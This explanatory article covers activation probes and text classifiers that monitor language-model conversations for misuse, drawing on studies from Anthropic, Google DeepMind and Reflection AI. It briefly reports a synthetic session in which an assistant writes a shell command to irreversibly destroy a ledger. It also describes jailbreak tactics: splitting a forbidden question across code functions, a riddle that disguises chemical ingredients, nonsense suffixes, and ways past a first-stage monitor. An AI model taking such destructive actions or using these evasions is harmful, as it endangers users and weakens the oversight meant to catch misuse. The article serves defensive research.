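# Screening for AI misuse by reading a model's internal states

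## What is screened, and at what point in a response?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, screen their traffic for users who want help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. GovAI's August 2026 report, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists monitoring as one of five safeguards in current use, along with filtering the training data, training the model further to shape its behaviour, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before release.

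Developers monitor for misuse because refusal training does not stop a determined user. A jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, so an attacker does not need a new one for every step of a project. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods too weak to make a model reliably reject harmful requests, so their team at Google DeepMind works on checks that run alongside the model.

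The established check is a text classifier, a separate language model that judges the written prompt, the response, or both. It adds to the cost of every request. Kramár and colleagues note that the bill can double if the second model is about as capable as the first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, give about 25% extra for a smaller one. A text classifier can also miss harmful text in disguise. A probe does without the second model. It is a small classifier whose input is the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes anyway on its way to each word, and its output is a harm score. A score above a chosen threshold is a flag, and the operator's software then blocks the response or takes some other step. (Researchers also build probes to catch models that deceive their own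 operators. That is a separate problem from misuse by users.)

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the first part, attention, as moving information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second part, a small neural network called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

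Each layer adds its output to a token's vector. If *e* is the embedding and *o*₁, *o*₂, *o*₃ are the outputs of the first three layers, then the vector that enters the fourth layer is *e* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + *o*₃. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most misuse probes read it. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "overwrite" also carries information about the context. It can differ between a request to clean up a test database and a request to destroy a company's accounts, and a probe depends on such differences.

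A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores. The activations at a middle layer therefore exist before the next token does. *PGuard* (2026) describes a probe-based safeguard from Alibaba that uses the activations at position *t* to judge the text up to and including token *t*, while the same forward pass predicts token *t* + 1.

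The head start is only part of one forward pass, which is less than one token. A probe may pick up signs of where a response is heading, because the model uses the vectors the probe reads to continue the response, but the probe cannot read text the model has yet to write.

### Where probes come from

Linear probes began as a way to study image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier, which is little more than a weighted sum, to the activations at each layer and measured how well it predicted the image's category. They compared their probes to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end.

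In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction in the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a jailbreak suffix of nonsense text, even though the suffix got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. The model was complying with requests that could still be identified as harmful from its activations. This finding makes misuse probes plausible, although it comes from one small model and from attacks that weren't designed to evade the probe.

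Later work developed monitors for oversight. A 2024 workshop abstract, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that probes were competitive with text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use both. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed using low-compute probes as a first check and sending suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more compute. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it was using probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic described a production system with a probe as its first stage.

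### One request, from prompt to tool call

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI, which makes the model Beam, includes excerpts from a synthetic session with simulated tools. The session passes through every stage at which a monitor can act. A user presents the work as the routine closing of a billing system. In the first message, the user asks the assistant to check that the machines are reachable and to list what is on them. Later, the user asks it to overwrite a ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the contents. The assistant reasons about the task and writes a shell command to do it.

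In a step called prefill, the model processes the tokens of a message together before it produces any of its own. Both an input filter, meaning a text classifier that judges only the prompt, and a probe can screen the message at this stage. In *PGuard*, the probe classifies the prompt before the response begins. The Gemini study covers only this stage. So does the *Cost-Effective* study by Cunningham and colleagues, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes.

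A check on the prompt does not cover what the model then writes. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer starts to describe a synthesis route after several paragraphs. Attackers can also make a harmful prompt look harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that people split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it.

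Many models write out reasoning before they answer. The tokens in this reasoning have activations, so a probe can score them as they appear. In the billing session, the probe raised no alert at the first message. Its score crossed the threshold on the request to destroy the ledger, and again on the assistant's reasoning and command. The team also ran the language model Kimi K3 as a text monitor, and it flagged none of these. The team chose this example to show a successful detection, so it doesn't indicate how often either monitor succeeds.

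Most services then stream the answer, showing it to the user token by token as it is generated. An output filter judges the response, and an attacker can exploit a filter that has only the response to judge. Anthropic's team describe a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid, while "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" stand for its ingredients. The answer seems merely whimsical on its own. An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first assesses the prompt, then judges the response in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt.

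A probe on the response has the prompt as context without extra work, because attention has already carried information from the prompt into the response's vectors. Cunningham and colleagues also point out in the *Cost-Effective* study that a probe can produce its scores while the main model is generating, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass.

Some responses end in a tool call, which is text that software carries out, such as a command, a web search or an email. The result returns to the model as new input, and the model responds again. A finished tool call is a good point to screen because the software can hold it while a monitor inspects it. Long sessions with tools also make it harder to decide what to screen. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) deals with sessions that are unsafe even though no single message in them is harmful. Developers may therefore score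 a whole trace, which is the full record of messages, reasoning and tool calls, or divide it into chunks of one request, action or explanation and label each chunk separately.

A score at any of these stages has no effect until software acts on it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) distinguishes inline probes, which are part of the generation process and can abort a request before the next token, from asynchronous probes, which add no delay but can only monitor. In Anthropic's system, a single flag during streaming blocks everything after it.

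### Three meanings of "before"

When developers say that a probe catches misuse before harm occurs, as they often do, "before" can refer to three different moments, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A monitor can screen the prompt before the model writes any output. If it flags the prompt, the model writes nothing and the user receives no harmful text, but the monitor has to judge from the request alone.

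**Before the harmful part of an output.** To test whether a monitor raises an alarm this early, someone must mark where the harm starts. Lenin and colleagues call that point the onset and define it as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a response restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a harmful procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) measured how far into a harmful response each monitor first raised an alarm. The median for their fastest probe was 14% of the way through. They note that this does not establish whether the alarm came before the harmful content. Even an early alarm can come after the harm starts, because many harmful responses are harmful from the first word.

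Alfano and colleagues compared alerts with labelled harm. Their test set had 2,828 traces with at least one harmful chunk. At the looser of their two threshold settings, the first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 279 traces, inside it in 1,586, and after it in 795. The probe never fired in the other 168. The 279 early alerts are hard to interpret because they fell on chunks the labelling model had marked harmless. Some may be false alarms, but others may have caught harm that the labelling model missed, since the researchers looked through flagged chunks of this kind and found that many appeared to contain harm.

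A response can be screened before the user sees the text or a tool executes it. Whether an alert comes in time depends as much on the serving software as on the monitor. If the software displays each token immediately, an alert on the first harmful token comes too late to keep the user from seeing it. If the software holds tokens back, an alert can come after the harmful text begins and still be in time. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a hidden buffer that releases each sentence only after a text monitor has checked it, while the model keeps writing. Reflection AI's test setup released each token only once its probe score had arrived. Holding back the entire response would be safest, but the user would wait as long as if there were no streaming.

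Streaming also introduces two kinds of error, which Lenin and colleagues add to the usual misses and false alarms. A monitor may flag an opening that would have continued harmlessly, or it may correctly flag a response only after the user has read the dangerous part.

### Measuring a monitor

The table gives invented results for a monitor that screened 10,000 conversations. In 100 of them, the user tried to get harmful help. The model refused 60 of those attempts and complied with 40.

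| Conversations | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Harmful request, model refuses | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Harmful request, model complies | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Even with these rates, more than half of the 189 flags fell on innocent users, because innocent users are so much more common. The imbalance is usually far greater in real traffic, so developers worry even about false-positive rates well below 1%.

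The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain harmful help without being stopped. Here it is 4 of 100, or 4%, and without the monitor it would have been 40%. The rate depends on the model's own refusals as well as on the monitor, so the same probe can yield very different rates on two models.

Moving the threshold changes every number in the last two columns. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless conversations, so recall means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues used two thresholds, set to flag at most 1% and at most 5% of harmless traces in a calibration set. The probe's recall on harmful chunks in the test set was 65.0% at the stricter threshold and 93.1% at the looser one.

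The false-alarm rate also depends on whether chunks or whole traces are counted. At the loose setting, the same probe flagged only 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless traces but 5.44% of the traces, because one false alarm in any chunk flags the whole trace, however long it is.

Attack success rates also depend on when a flag must come for an attack to count as blocked. When Reflection AI's team replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe had flagged it by the end of the response. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, Anthropic's team similarly counted a flag at any point during generation as a successful defence, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. Both rules count an attack as a failure even if the attacker had read most of a dangerous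 answer before it was flagged.

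## How does a probe turn activations into a harm score?

The simplest misuse probe is a weighted sum. It multiplies each number in a token's activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant called the bias. The total inside the brackets is the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns the logit into a score. A logit of −4 becomes about 0.02, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of +3 becomes about 0.95. If *h* had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and *w* were (1.5, 0.5, −2) with *b* = −1, the logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 and the score about 0.62.

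Developers train the probe on labelled examples. They run the text through the main model, which stays frozen, collect the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a harmful example and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than uncertain ones. For a harmful example, the error is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 3.9 at a score of 0.02. This procedure is called logistic regression. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat logistic regression on a single layer as the baseline for more elaborate probes.

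Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so developers usually try several and keep the one with the best results on held-out data. They can also avoid the choice by joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector, as Anthropic's team did for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A weighted sum over the joined vector is the same as adding up one weighted sum per layer, so the probe is still linear but has more weights. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the dimensions Cunningham and colleagues use in an example, the probe would have 188,416 weights, compared with billions in a small language model.

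A linear probe depends heavily on what the main model has already computed. It can add up signs of harm, but it can't represent every way of combining them. For example, no weighted sum of two signs can be high when exactly one is present and low when both or neither are. If harm in some domain depended on a pattern like that, the main model would have to compute the pattern before a linear probe could detect it.

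### One text, thousands of scores

A long prompt produces thousands of activation vectors, but the operator needs a single harm score. In the *Cost-Effective* study, Cunningham and colleagues compared three ways to produce that score, using prompts that ask for help with biological weapons.

The mean-token probe averages the vectors of all the tokens and scores the average. It did worst, because a short dangerous passage hardly affects the average of a long text. Twenty harmful tokens in a 2,000-token prompt are only 1% of the tokens averaged.

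Another version keeps the same training but scores every token separately once the probe is in use. It then combines the scores in an exponential moving average (EMA), which mixes each new score *s* with the running value:

EMAₜ = 0.5 × *s*ₜ + 0.5 × EMAₜ₋₁

The prompt's harm score is the highest value the running average reaches. A single token scoring 0.9 among zeros raises it to 0.45, and three such tokens in a row raise it to 0.79. This probe clearly outperformed the mean-token probe. Both were trained the same way, so the gain came from how this probe combined the token scores.

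The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads only the activations at the end of that question. By then, the model's attention has gathered relevant information from the whole text into those activations. The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe, but the main model has to process the extra question every time.

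### When the label covers more than the probe has seen

All three probes score a finished prompt. Screening a streamed response is harder, because the probe must give a usable score at every token, while the training label usually covers the whole exchange. For example, two responses might open with the same harmless paragraph about pesticides, but one then recommends protective gloves and is labeled "harmless", while the other explains how to make a nerve agent and is labeled "harmful".

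The two exchanges have identical activations during their shared opening, so the probe has to give both the same score there. If training applies each exchange's label to every token, a score of 0.5 gives the lowest total error. More generally, the score moves towards the share of exchanges with that opening that turn out harmful. This is a sensible forecast of how the exchange will end but a poor basis for blocking it, since nothing harmful has appeared yet.

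*Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses the problem with two changes to training. The first is smoothing, in which Cunningham and colleagues average each token's logit with the logits of the 15 tokens before it. One logit of +10 after fifteen at −4 gives an average of about −3.1, which is still well on the harmless side of zero. Smoothing also adds some delay. If the logits switch from −4 to +3 when the harm begins, the 16-token average rises above zero only at the tenth harmful token.

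They also changed how much each position counts. The loss for an exchange is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each position, and the weights come from a softmax of the smoothed logits:

weightₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / τ)

Here *z̄*ₜ is the smoothed logit at position *t*, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and τ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest logits, and a very high one weights all positions equally. Anthropic's team used a temperature of 1.

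An exchange with just two positions shows the effect. Suppose that the smoothed logit is −4 at the first and +3 at the second.

| | First position (−4) | Second position (+3) | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight | 0.001 | 0.999 | | |
| Loss if the exchange is harmful | 4.02 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmless | 0.02 | 3.05 | 1.53 | 3.05 |

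If the harm in the harmful exchange begins at the second position, the probe has done what its developers want by giving a low score while the text was harmless and a high score once it was harmful. The plain average still gives a loss of 2.03, nearly all of it from the first position, so training would raise the score of the harmless opening. The weighted loss is 0.05, so training would barely change the probe.

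In the harmless exchange, the +3 is a false alarm. A plain average dilutes this mistake with the correct score at the first position, giving a loss of 1.53. The softmax weights give 3.05, nearly the full loss from the false alarm. Training with these weights therefore strongly penalizes any confident harmful score in a harmless exchange. This suits a system in which one false flag is enough to interrupt a legitimate user.

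The weights depend on the signed logit, not its absolute value. Cunningham and colleagues point out that weighting by absolute value would also emphasise confident harmless scores and bring back the penalty on innocent openings.

The protection is weaker when the harm is brief and the exchange is long. With 999 positions at −4 and one at +3, the small weights add up, and the harmless positions receive 48% of the weight at a temperature of 1. If a passage of 100 harmful positions follows 900 harmless ones, the harmless positions receive less than 1%. Lowering the temperature also helps. At 0.1, the single position at +3 would receive practically all the weight.

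Training smooths the logits with the 16-token average, but once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces it, so the software stores only one number between tokens instead of a buffer of recent logits. The team didn't try training with the exponential average because the 16-token version worked well.

### Which parts of the training matter

To measure how much each choice contributed, Anthropic's team trained variants of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people's exchanges were used in training. The team set each variant's threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, so no variant could look better just by flagging more.

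The variant with neither smoothing nor softmax weights had the highest attack success rate. Adding either one lowered it, and adding both lowered it most. Averaging over about 16 tokens was close to ideal, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried a loss built on the highest score so far. It matches streaming more directly, because one high score is enough to stop a response. But training can then learn only from the highest-scoring position, which can make it hard to find good weights. To ease this problem, they also tried starting with ordinary scores and gradually moving to the highest score. Both versions did worse than the softmax weights.

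The number of layers mattered too. The probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers let through more. Different layers may carry different evidence, or the larger probe may do better simply because it has more weights, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations. All of these comparisons use old attacks. The people who wrote them were not trying to get past these probes, so the variants might rank differently against attacks aimed at them.

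The source of the labels made less difference. The team first used soft labels, which were scores between 0 and 1 from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain harmful-or-harmless labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data didn't improve the probe.

### Probes with memory

A smoothed linear probe combines the scores of only the last few tokens. The main model's attention brings earlier context into each vector, but mainly context that helps predict the next token, which may not include everything a misuse monitor needs. For example, a command to delete files is more likely to be misuse if the user admitted 5,000 tokens earlier that the server belongs to someone else.

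Several teams have therefore built probes that carry information forward themselves. Kramár and colleagues designed theirs for long contexts. Reflection AI's probe for Beam, the Iris Cyber Probe, uses a small recurrent unit, a network that updates a fixed-size memory at every token.

The Iris probe reads a single layer of Beam, where each token's vector has 5,120 numbers. It rescales the vector and compresses it to 64 features with a learned weighted sum for each feature, followed by a nonlinear function. This compression uses about 94% of the probe's 349,697 parameters. The 64 features then go into a minGRU, a simplified version of an older recurrent design, the gated recurrent unit. Its memory *m* is a list of 128 numbers that starts at zero in each conversation. At every token, the unit computes a candidate memory *c* and a gate *g*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and mixes the candidate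 with the old memory:

*m*ₜ = *g*ₜ × *c*ₜ + (1 − *g*ₜ) × *m*ₜ₋₁

This is the exponential moving average again, except that a gate replaces the fixed 0.5. The gate depends on the current token and can differ for each of the 128 numbers. When it is close to 0, the old value barely changes, so a detail from an early message can still influence the score thousands of tokens later. When it is close to 1, the new token overwrites the old value. A final weighted sum and a sigmoid turn the memory into a harm score. The computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets.

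Alfano and colleagues compared this design with five others, using the same data and chunk labels for all six. Their main metric is a partial AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful cases above harmless ones at false-positive rates of up to 10%. This is different from recall, and they scale it so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe design | Ranking chunks | Ranking whole traces |
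|---|---|---|
| Recurrent unit (Iris) | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| No memory, each token alone | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 0.930 |

Memory clearly helped probes find the harmful chunk, but helped only slightly with recognising that a trace contained harm somewhere. This makes sense because a trace with several harmful chunks gives a probe several chances to detect harm. Full attention over earlier tokens performed almost as well as the recurrent unit, but it needs more computation per token as the conversation gets longer.

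Memory was not enough by itself, though. Fixed-query attention also uses the whole conversation, by averaging over tokens with weights that depend on their content, but it was worse at locating harm than the probe with no memory. One plausible reason is that a harmful passage stays in the average after the conversation has moved on, whereas the recurrent unit can overwrite it.

Fixed-query attention resembles probes from Google and OpenAI, and the memoryless design is related to Anthropic's linear probe. However, the results cannot be used to rank the companies' systems, because Alfano and colleagues built their own versions. Their memoryless probe, for example, reads a single layer of Beam, whereas Anthropic's best probe read every layer of Claude.

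### A million labelled chunks

To learn where harm occurs, a probe needs training data that marks the location. Reflection AI's training set contains 52,387 conversations totaling about 2.1 billion tokens. Just over half came from deployment and most of the rest from an automated red-teaming campaign, in which one language model attacks another. The remainder came from two data vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake.

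In the red-teaming campaign, the attacking model starts with a goal and a description of a computer environment. It can send messages, change some tool results before the target sees them, and go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. The goal alone doesn't determine the right label, since the target may refuse a harmful request or offer only defensive advice. Labeling the whole trace as harmful would train the probe to count refusals as harmful.

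Alfano and colleagues had a language model label the conversations. It first divides each conversation into chunks, starting a new one where the intent or activity changes. Then, for each chunk, it works through a fixed set of branching questions about the company's cyber policy, using only the conversation up to that point. When an answer is uncertain, it asks more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every remaining branch leads to the same answer. Otherwise, the chunk stays in the conversation as context, but errors on it don't count against the probe.

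The process produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful. Labelling each chunk takes several calls to a language model, which would be expensive on live traffic but only has to be done once for training. The labels also hold the probe to the language model's interpretation of the policy, including its mistakes.

By design, a chunk may contain both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it. If only the tool call were labelled harmful, training would penalise a probe for flagging harm while the model was still planning the call.

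The team ran every conversation through Beam to obtain the activations, regardless of which model had written it. They trained the probe with a version of Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss, applied to the tokens within each chunk without 16-token smoothing. They set the temperature to 0.1, which gives the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight. If two tokens have logits of 3.0 and 2.8, the higher one gets 88% of the weight, compared with 55% at a temperature of 1. Reflection AI's version also treats the weights as constants when it updates the probe, so training cannot reduce the loss just by shifting weight between tokens.

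To test whether chunk labels were worth the effort, the team trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per trace, which was "harmful" if any of its chunks was. The table gives the results for one pair, using the same partial AUROC as before.

| Labels used in training | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance | Whole traces |
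|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe with trace labels was slightly better at picking out traces that contained harm, but not much better than chance at identifying which request or response was harmful. Two more pairs with different training settings showed the same pattern. Trace labels could be enough for a company that wants to review suspicious accounts after the fact, but a company that wants to stop a response midway, and let the conversation continue after a refusal, needs a probe that can locate the harm.

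The gap may be inflated because the same process labelled the chunks for both training and testing, so a probe can score well by reproducing the labelling model's mistakes. Even with chunk labels, a probe doesn't locate harm exactly. At the looser of its two thresholds, the Iris probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in traces that contained harm elsewhere, although some of those chunks may be mislabelled.

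The Iris probe kept improving as the number of labelled chunks grew to about a million, with no clear plateau. At 10,000 chunks it was no better than the memoryless probe, and it became better at locating harm only with more data. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after a quarter of its training set. The two teams worked on different harms with different labels, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the general expectation that a more flexible probe needs more examples and can make use of them.

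### Retraining the last layers

Developers can also use part of the main model to judge the text. The suffix probe partly does this, since it adds a question about the text before reading the activations. Tillman and Mossing call their version prompted probing and tested it on a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o with four tasks, including detecting harassment and violence. They recommend it when a service can spare the extra computation, because it needs fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe and works well on unfamiliar data. Placing the question after the text also saves computation when a company screens for many kinds of harm, because the model processes the text once and then only a short question for each category.

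In the *Cost-Effective* study, Cunningham and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's final layers to act as a detector. The prompt passes through the model as usual until a chosen layer, where the computation splits between the original final layers, which produce the response, and the retrained copy. The text for the detector ends with a question about biological harm and the beginning of an answer, which the copy was trained to continue with either "harmful" or "not". Because the original layers stay the same, the detector cannot damage the model's ordinary abilities, and developers can update it without changing the model that users talk to.

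The team trained these detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Retraining only the last layer gave about the same accuracy as a separate text classifier one quarter the size of the main model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better. This suggests that the earlier layers had already extracted most of the information the task needs, and that one layer was enough to turn it into an answer.

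Oddly, the partly retrained detectors had much higher losses on data like their training data than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. The test included types of disguise missing from the training data, so the researchers think the larger model underneath helps the detector generalise to new examples. If they are right, a developer who chose between detectors by their loss on data like the training data would pick the wrong one.

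The method takes more computation than a linear probe. In the team's illustrative figures, a detector with one retrained layer adds 4.25% to the main model's computation, while an EMA probe adds 0.1%. (Anthropic keeps the real figures confidential.) Streaming is also harder because the question has to come after the text, so the system would need to process it again each time it checked a growing response. The researchers avoided this by screening only prompts. Their attack data came from people trying to beat other classifiers on other models, and they say the detectors must be tested against direct attacks before anyone deploys them.

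### Rules over small concepts

If a probe gives an exchange a harm score of 0.97, the operator knows that the activations resemble those from harmful training examples, but not which feature of the exchange caused the high score. When the company changes its policy, it has to relabel examples and retrain the probe.

A sparse autoencoder can make the evidence easier to read. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary, and researchers can often match individual entries to recognisable concepts. Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about 512,000 entries, with around 64 active per token, and fitted their classifier to roughly the thousand entries that best distinguished the two classes. Their classifier outperformed a probe on the raw activations in their tests, though they note that other groups have found little or no benefit in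 many settings. Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, and it may not contain the concept needed to apply a given policy.

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, start from the other end, by choosing the concepts first. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, telling someone to click on something, or discussing taxation. A detector estimates which elements are present at each token, and written rules combine them. The rule for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away information, is:

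create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

The rule for detecting a tax scam is "threaten AND taxation". It fires only when both elements are present, so a user can ask about a tax return without setting it off. Operators can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the elements it needs already exist. When a rule fires, they can see which elements set it off and at which words.

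To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts for each element. They then told the protected model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. The signal was weaker when the model only read the texts. The researchers used the attention outputs of several neighbouring layers because these identified the elements in 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 82.3% for the MLP outputs. The detector is a three-layer recurrent network that processes five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each element.

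The main test used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, the researchers added 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about an ethnic group's history. GAVEL flagged almost none of them. A detector that learned each kind of misuse as a single broad category flagged 7% on average, and 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. This is good evidence that splitting a category into smaller concepts can reduce false alarms on related subjects. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the test may have been easier than screening real users' conversations.

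GAVEL had more trouble with ordinary conversations than with the related ones. In a test on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, it flagged 0.8% of those from DialogueSum and 8.8% of those from UltraChat. The higher rate would make it unsuitable for automatically blocking conversations in a public chatbot. Part of the cause may be that the rules in these experiments counted an element as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. A user who asks for a birthday poem and later asks how to reset a password could therefore trigger the phishing rule, because the assistant has created content and, many messages later, told the user to click on a link. Counting only elements that appear close together would prevent this, but it could also miss a romance scam that builds trust over several days before asking for money.

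## Do probes detect misuse as well as classifiers that read text?

Probes cost far less to run than text classifiers but may catch less misuse, depending on the text classifier and the task. In Anthropic's tests, a good probe roughly matched a small text classifier trained for the same job. In some comparisons, probes did better than large general-purpose models that judge text from written instructions, and in others they did worse.

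### Text classifiers trained for the same job

Probes and text classifiers are easiest to compare when they learn from the same data. In the *Cost-Effective* study, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and several sizes of text classifier on the same synthetic prompts about biological weapons. The four smaller classifiers need about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation as the main model. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were disguised questions about dangerous biology, and the rest came from an earlier exercise in which people attacked a Claude model's safeguards and got harmful answers. Some of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection with many requests that only look harmful, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary use.

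The team summarised each monitor's accuracy as its average recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On a linear scale, the average would mostly reflect false-positive rates that are too high for a deployed system.

The EMA and suffix probes both scored between the 2% classifier and the 9% classifier. The mean-token probe did worse than the smallest classifier. All three probes did worse than the detector with one retrained layer, which performed about as well as the 25% classifier. Anthropic's summary says that detector did slightly better than the 25% classifier, but the detailed results describe the two as similar. The researchers caution that small classifiers would improve with much more training data, perhaps enough to make them the better choice.

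In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared their stronger, all-layer probe with two exchange classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. They trained all three monitors on the same kind of data and reused the 7,000 recorded attacks and the WildChat thresholds from their comparison of probe variants. The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the Haiku classifier.

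Although the probe and the text classifiers had equal false-positive rates on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. General chatbot conversations include few questions from working chemists and biologists, so a threshold set on them can hide this weakness. The near-tie with Haiku therefore somewhat overstates how well the probe would perform for a company with many scientists among its users.

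### Different mistakes

Anthropic's team also combined monitors in pairs by averaging their logits. Substantially fewer attacks got past the probe and the Haiku classifier together than past either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers helped only a little, although that pair costs more to run.

A simple model shows why the choice of partner matters. Suppose each monitor's logit is the correct value plus a random error. Both errors have variance σ², and the correlation between them is ρ. The error of the averaged logit then has this variance:

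σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the correlation ρ between the monitors' errors is 1, they make identical mistakes and averaging does not reduce the variance. Averaging reduces the variance by 5% when ρ is 0.9 and by 25% when ρ is 0.5.

To test this, the researchers ranked the recorded attacks by each monitor's score and compared the rankings. The probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than the smaller text classifier did. Poor accuracy is unlikely to explain this, because the probe was more accurate than the smaller text classifier. The probe seems to pick up some signs of harm that the text classifiers miss, and vice versa. The rankings don't show what those signs are.

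In the pairing experiment, the team tuned each pair's weights on the same attacks it used to measure success, which inflates every pair's results. But for the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights did almost as well as the tuned ones, so this flaw can't account for much of that pair's gain.

The *Cost-Effective* study found another sign that monitors make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues first screened prompts with a monitor that needs little compute, then sent only those it didn't score as safe to a classifier built on the full-size model. This two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though it didn't average their scores. The first monitor probably dismissed many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, and few harmful ones that it would have caught. This advantage could disappear if attackers learned to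 get past the first monitor, because their prompts would then never reach the large classifier.

Adding a text monitor to a probe can improve results even if the text monitor is the weaker of the two. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested this by averaging the two scores on the cases where the probe was least certain. Adding a fine-tuned model with only 1 billion parameters improved the results, although that model alone did worse than the probe. No combination exceeded the peak accuracy of the best text monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

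### Large models with written instructions

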